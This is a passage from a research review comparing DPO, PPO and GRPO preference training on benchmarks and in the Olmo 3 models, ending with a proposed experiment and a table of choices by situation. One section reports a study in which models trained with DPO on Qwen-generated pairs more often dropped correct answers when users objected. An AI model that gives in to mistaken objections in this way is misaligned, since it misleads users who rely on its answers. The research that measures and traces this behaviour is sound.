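PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, but its overall advantage was only 0.7 points, while changing the dataset moved DPO's average by up to 6.3 points. PPO's 2.3-point average advantage in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO damaged safety badly and PPO did less damage. PPO's advantage in coding is more consistent across datasets.

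PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, even without examples in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues suggest this explains some of the gain in reasoning. If so, the gain should be smaller when the starting model already writes out its reasoning, as many current models do.

The researchers then improved the reward model in two ways. Increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's score on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, from 53% to 58%, but raised the policy's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more datasets raised its own RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6. A higher score on a reward-model benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

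PPO can also train on prompts without preference labels. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general training mix slightly lowered the overall average.

A smaller test with Llama 3 8B gave averages of 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO, and 65.8 for PPO with the larger reward model. The paper states in one sentence that DPO did better than PPO here, but both PPO averages are higher. PPO with the larger reward model and the mixed prompts scored 58.9, below the starting model's 61.3, so the choice of prompts outweighed PPO's usual advantage.

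### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons often use GRPO instead of PPO. They mostly support the 2024 finding that reinforcement learning can beat offline DPO, but the size of the advantage depends on the task.

Li compared GRPO and DPO on Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. Training the model to imitate correct solutions gave 54.4%, so part of GRPO's lead comes from DPO doing worse than imitation. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li did not run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

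The advantage disappeared on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth. Li suggests that the choice of method matters most when the score depends on answer format. Format can change scores a lot. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K with lenient answer extraction but 10.7% with strict matching.

Implementation mattered at least as much as the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two other variants of the GRPO loss scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, both below DPO.

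*ProMedical* (2026) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on medical questions, using the same scoring rubric for feedback. DPO scored 72.1%, PPO 74.2% and GRPO 76.4%. DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, so its lower score could be due to the algorithm or to the lack of fresh responses during training. The benchmark and the rubric come from the same project, so they may share biases.

PPO and GRPO were closer in *AgentArk* (2026), which used the same process reward model for both. PPO was more accurate in six of the eight combinations of training and test data, but the two methods never differed by more than 0.7 points. This and the medical result give little reason to prefer either method on quality, although GRPO doesn't require training a value network.

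### DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning

Developers can combine methods. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its open models Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 switched to GRPO for the last stage of training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), explains why the developers kept DPO. Training their model to imitate responses from Qwen 3 32B lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used the same responses as the chosen half of preference pairs, with responses from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected half, DPO raised the average to 72.9.

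They also tested the two stages separately on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average of ten benchmarks | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The combination had the best average, although each row is a single run. DPO's 0.8-point lead over reinforcement learning is weak evidence that DPO is the better algorithm, because DPO learned from the contrast between two other models' responses, while reinforcement learning used scores for the policy's own responses.

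Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace, shows what each stage changed in a finished model.

| Benchmark | Supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

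Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain in mathematics but undid part of DPO's gain in chat, even though a language model scored open-ended chat during that stage. In a separate experiment, the developers found that reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on mixed tasks preserved them. They removed the divergence penalty from the final stage and report that this did not cause overoptimisation.

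The developers also tried to reduce length bias before DPO. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was longer by more than about 540 tokens. For chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores after DPO, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model also scored higher on benchmarks. The developers suggest that concise responses made better use of the limited response length in that stage. Length can still predict the label after filtering, because the chosen response can still be the longer one in most pairs.

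Not every developer includes DPO. *Olmo 3* notes that most recent work on reasoning models had left out preference tuning, though SmolLM3 included it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without a preference stage. Few developers release their data and a checkpoint from every stage, so outsiders can rarely measure what each stage contributed.

### A hidden side effect of Olmo's preference data

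Olmo's open checkpoints allowed other researchers to trace sycophantic agreement to the DPO stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that the models answered correctly. They then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

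Olmo 3 7B gave in to a user's mistaken objection 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left the rate about the same. These rewards scored other tasks, so they provided little training signal against giving in.

The habit came from the two models that wrote the preference pairs. Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 models that Blank and colleagues trained with different pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' rates explained 76% of the variation.

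The preference pairs showed no obvious source of the sycophancy. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and in the 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, neither response showed the sycophancy that the test measured. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance, so agreement could not have predicted the labels. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy.

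An audit of visible features would therefore have missed the problem, but testing the source models for sycophancy before using their responses would have revealed it. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a larger pool of models caused less than half the increase, which fits Curci and colleagues' results on the value of using many generators.

Six other contrastive losses, including IPO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while imitating the chosen responses raised it less than half as much. The researchers did not fit a reward model to the pairs and optimise a policy against it, so we don't know whether PPO would also have raised sycophancy. Its reward model might have failed to learn such a weak signal.

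### A fair test of spurious features

We found no experiment that trains models with both DPO and either PPO or GRPO on the same preference pairs with a planted spurious feature. Moya et al. and Shuieh et al. planted features in data for DPO, while Wang et al. used GRPO with a deliberately biased judge. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that DPO amplifies spurious features in recommender systems. Its proof relies on the feature being more common among chosen responses, which would also mislead a reward model, so it does not show that DPO is worse than methods that use one.

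A direct test could extend the hotel task as follows.

1. **Use the same pairs and starting model.** Train DPO on the pairs, and train PPO's reward model on exactly the same pairs. The starting model should also be the reference policy for both.
2. **Include online DPO.** Label its responses with PPO's reward model, so that it differs from PPO mainly in the optimiser.
3. **Tune the methods equally.** Give each method the same number of trial runs, and choose settings without using the tests in which the correlation changes.
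4. **Match divergence.** Save checkpoints throughout training and compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference.
5. **Change the correlation.** Measure accuracy with the correlation kept, removed and reversed. Also test the reward model and DPO's implicit reward on all three sets.
6. **Control for length.** For open-ended answers, correct the judge's verdicts for length and check a sample against human judgments.
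7. **Repeat the runs.** Use several random seeds and report the variation.

Comparing policies at the same divergence matters because the same biased reward distorts a policy more at a smaller β. If DPO and PPO use different values of β, an effect of β could look like an effect of the method.

The reward model's results would help locate the cause. If the reward model and DPO's implicit reward lost the same amount of accuracy when the correlation reversed, they would have learned similar biases from the pairs. If the PPO policy even so relied on the feature more than the DPO policy did at equal divergence, PPO's search for high-scoring responses would be a likely cause.

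The hotel task alone is not enough, because the policy can only choose between two given hotels, not invent one with a larger lobby. A second task should let the policy produce more of the planted feature than any training response contains. For example, chosen answers could usually have one or two more headings than rejected ones, with content of known quality. The researchers could then count the headings each policy adds.

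Comparing methods requires several runs of each, because random variation between runs can be as large as the difference between methods. In Li's study, the scores of five DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, four runs per method are enough to detect a difference of about 3 points, but detecting a 1-point difference takes about 32 runs per method. Li also found a software fault that made runs with different seeds identical, so researchers should check that changing the seed changes the training.

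### Choosing by situation

The quality of the feedback matters more than the choice of algorithm. Reinforcement learning is attractive when an accurate checker provides the reward, but training for a long time to raise an unreliable judge's scores is dangerous. The table assumes that the developer has already inspected the preference data and can measure quality independently of the training reward.

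| Situation | Reasonable choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are checkable | Use GRPO or online DPO on fresh responses. Consider offline DPO first if good preference pairs are available. | Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh responses beat offline DPO in mathematics. In *Olmo 3*, DPO before reinforcement learning beat either stage alone. | Strong for fresh responses, moderate for adding DPO first |
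| Open-ended chat with a good judge | Use online or semi-online DPO, or well-tuned PPO. Control for length in training and evaluation. | Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests. PPO's average lead over offline DPO was only 0.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. | Moderate, because the evaluations depend heavily on language-model judges |
| Few preference pairs | Fit an explicit reward model, check it on held-out pairs, then use it to score responses to unlabelled prompts. | Explicit rewards did better than implicit ones as data became scarce in Shi and colleagues' tests. Below about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance. | Weak to moderate, because the direct tests used small models |
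| The judge is unreliable | Improve the labels first. Otherwise train briefly offline, stay close to the starting model and avoid repeated rounds with the same judge. | When nearly half the labels were reversed, iterative DPO did far worse than offline DPO in a study by Zhang, Zhou and Cai. Blank and colleagues show that offline DPO can still pass on a hidden bias. | Moderate for avoiding repeated rounds, weak for relying on offline DPO |
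| Compute is limited | Use offline DPO with judge-ranked pairs from several models, and stop early. If there is room for a reward model, use its predictions as soft labels. | DPO avoids generating responses during training. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train. Curci and colleagues found that judge-ranked pairs from many models worked best. | Strong on cost, moderate on quality |
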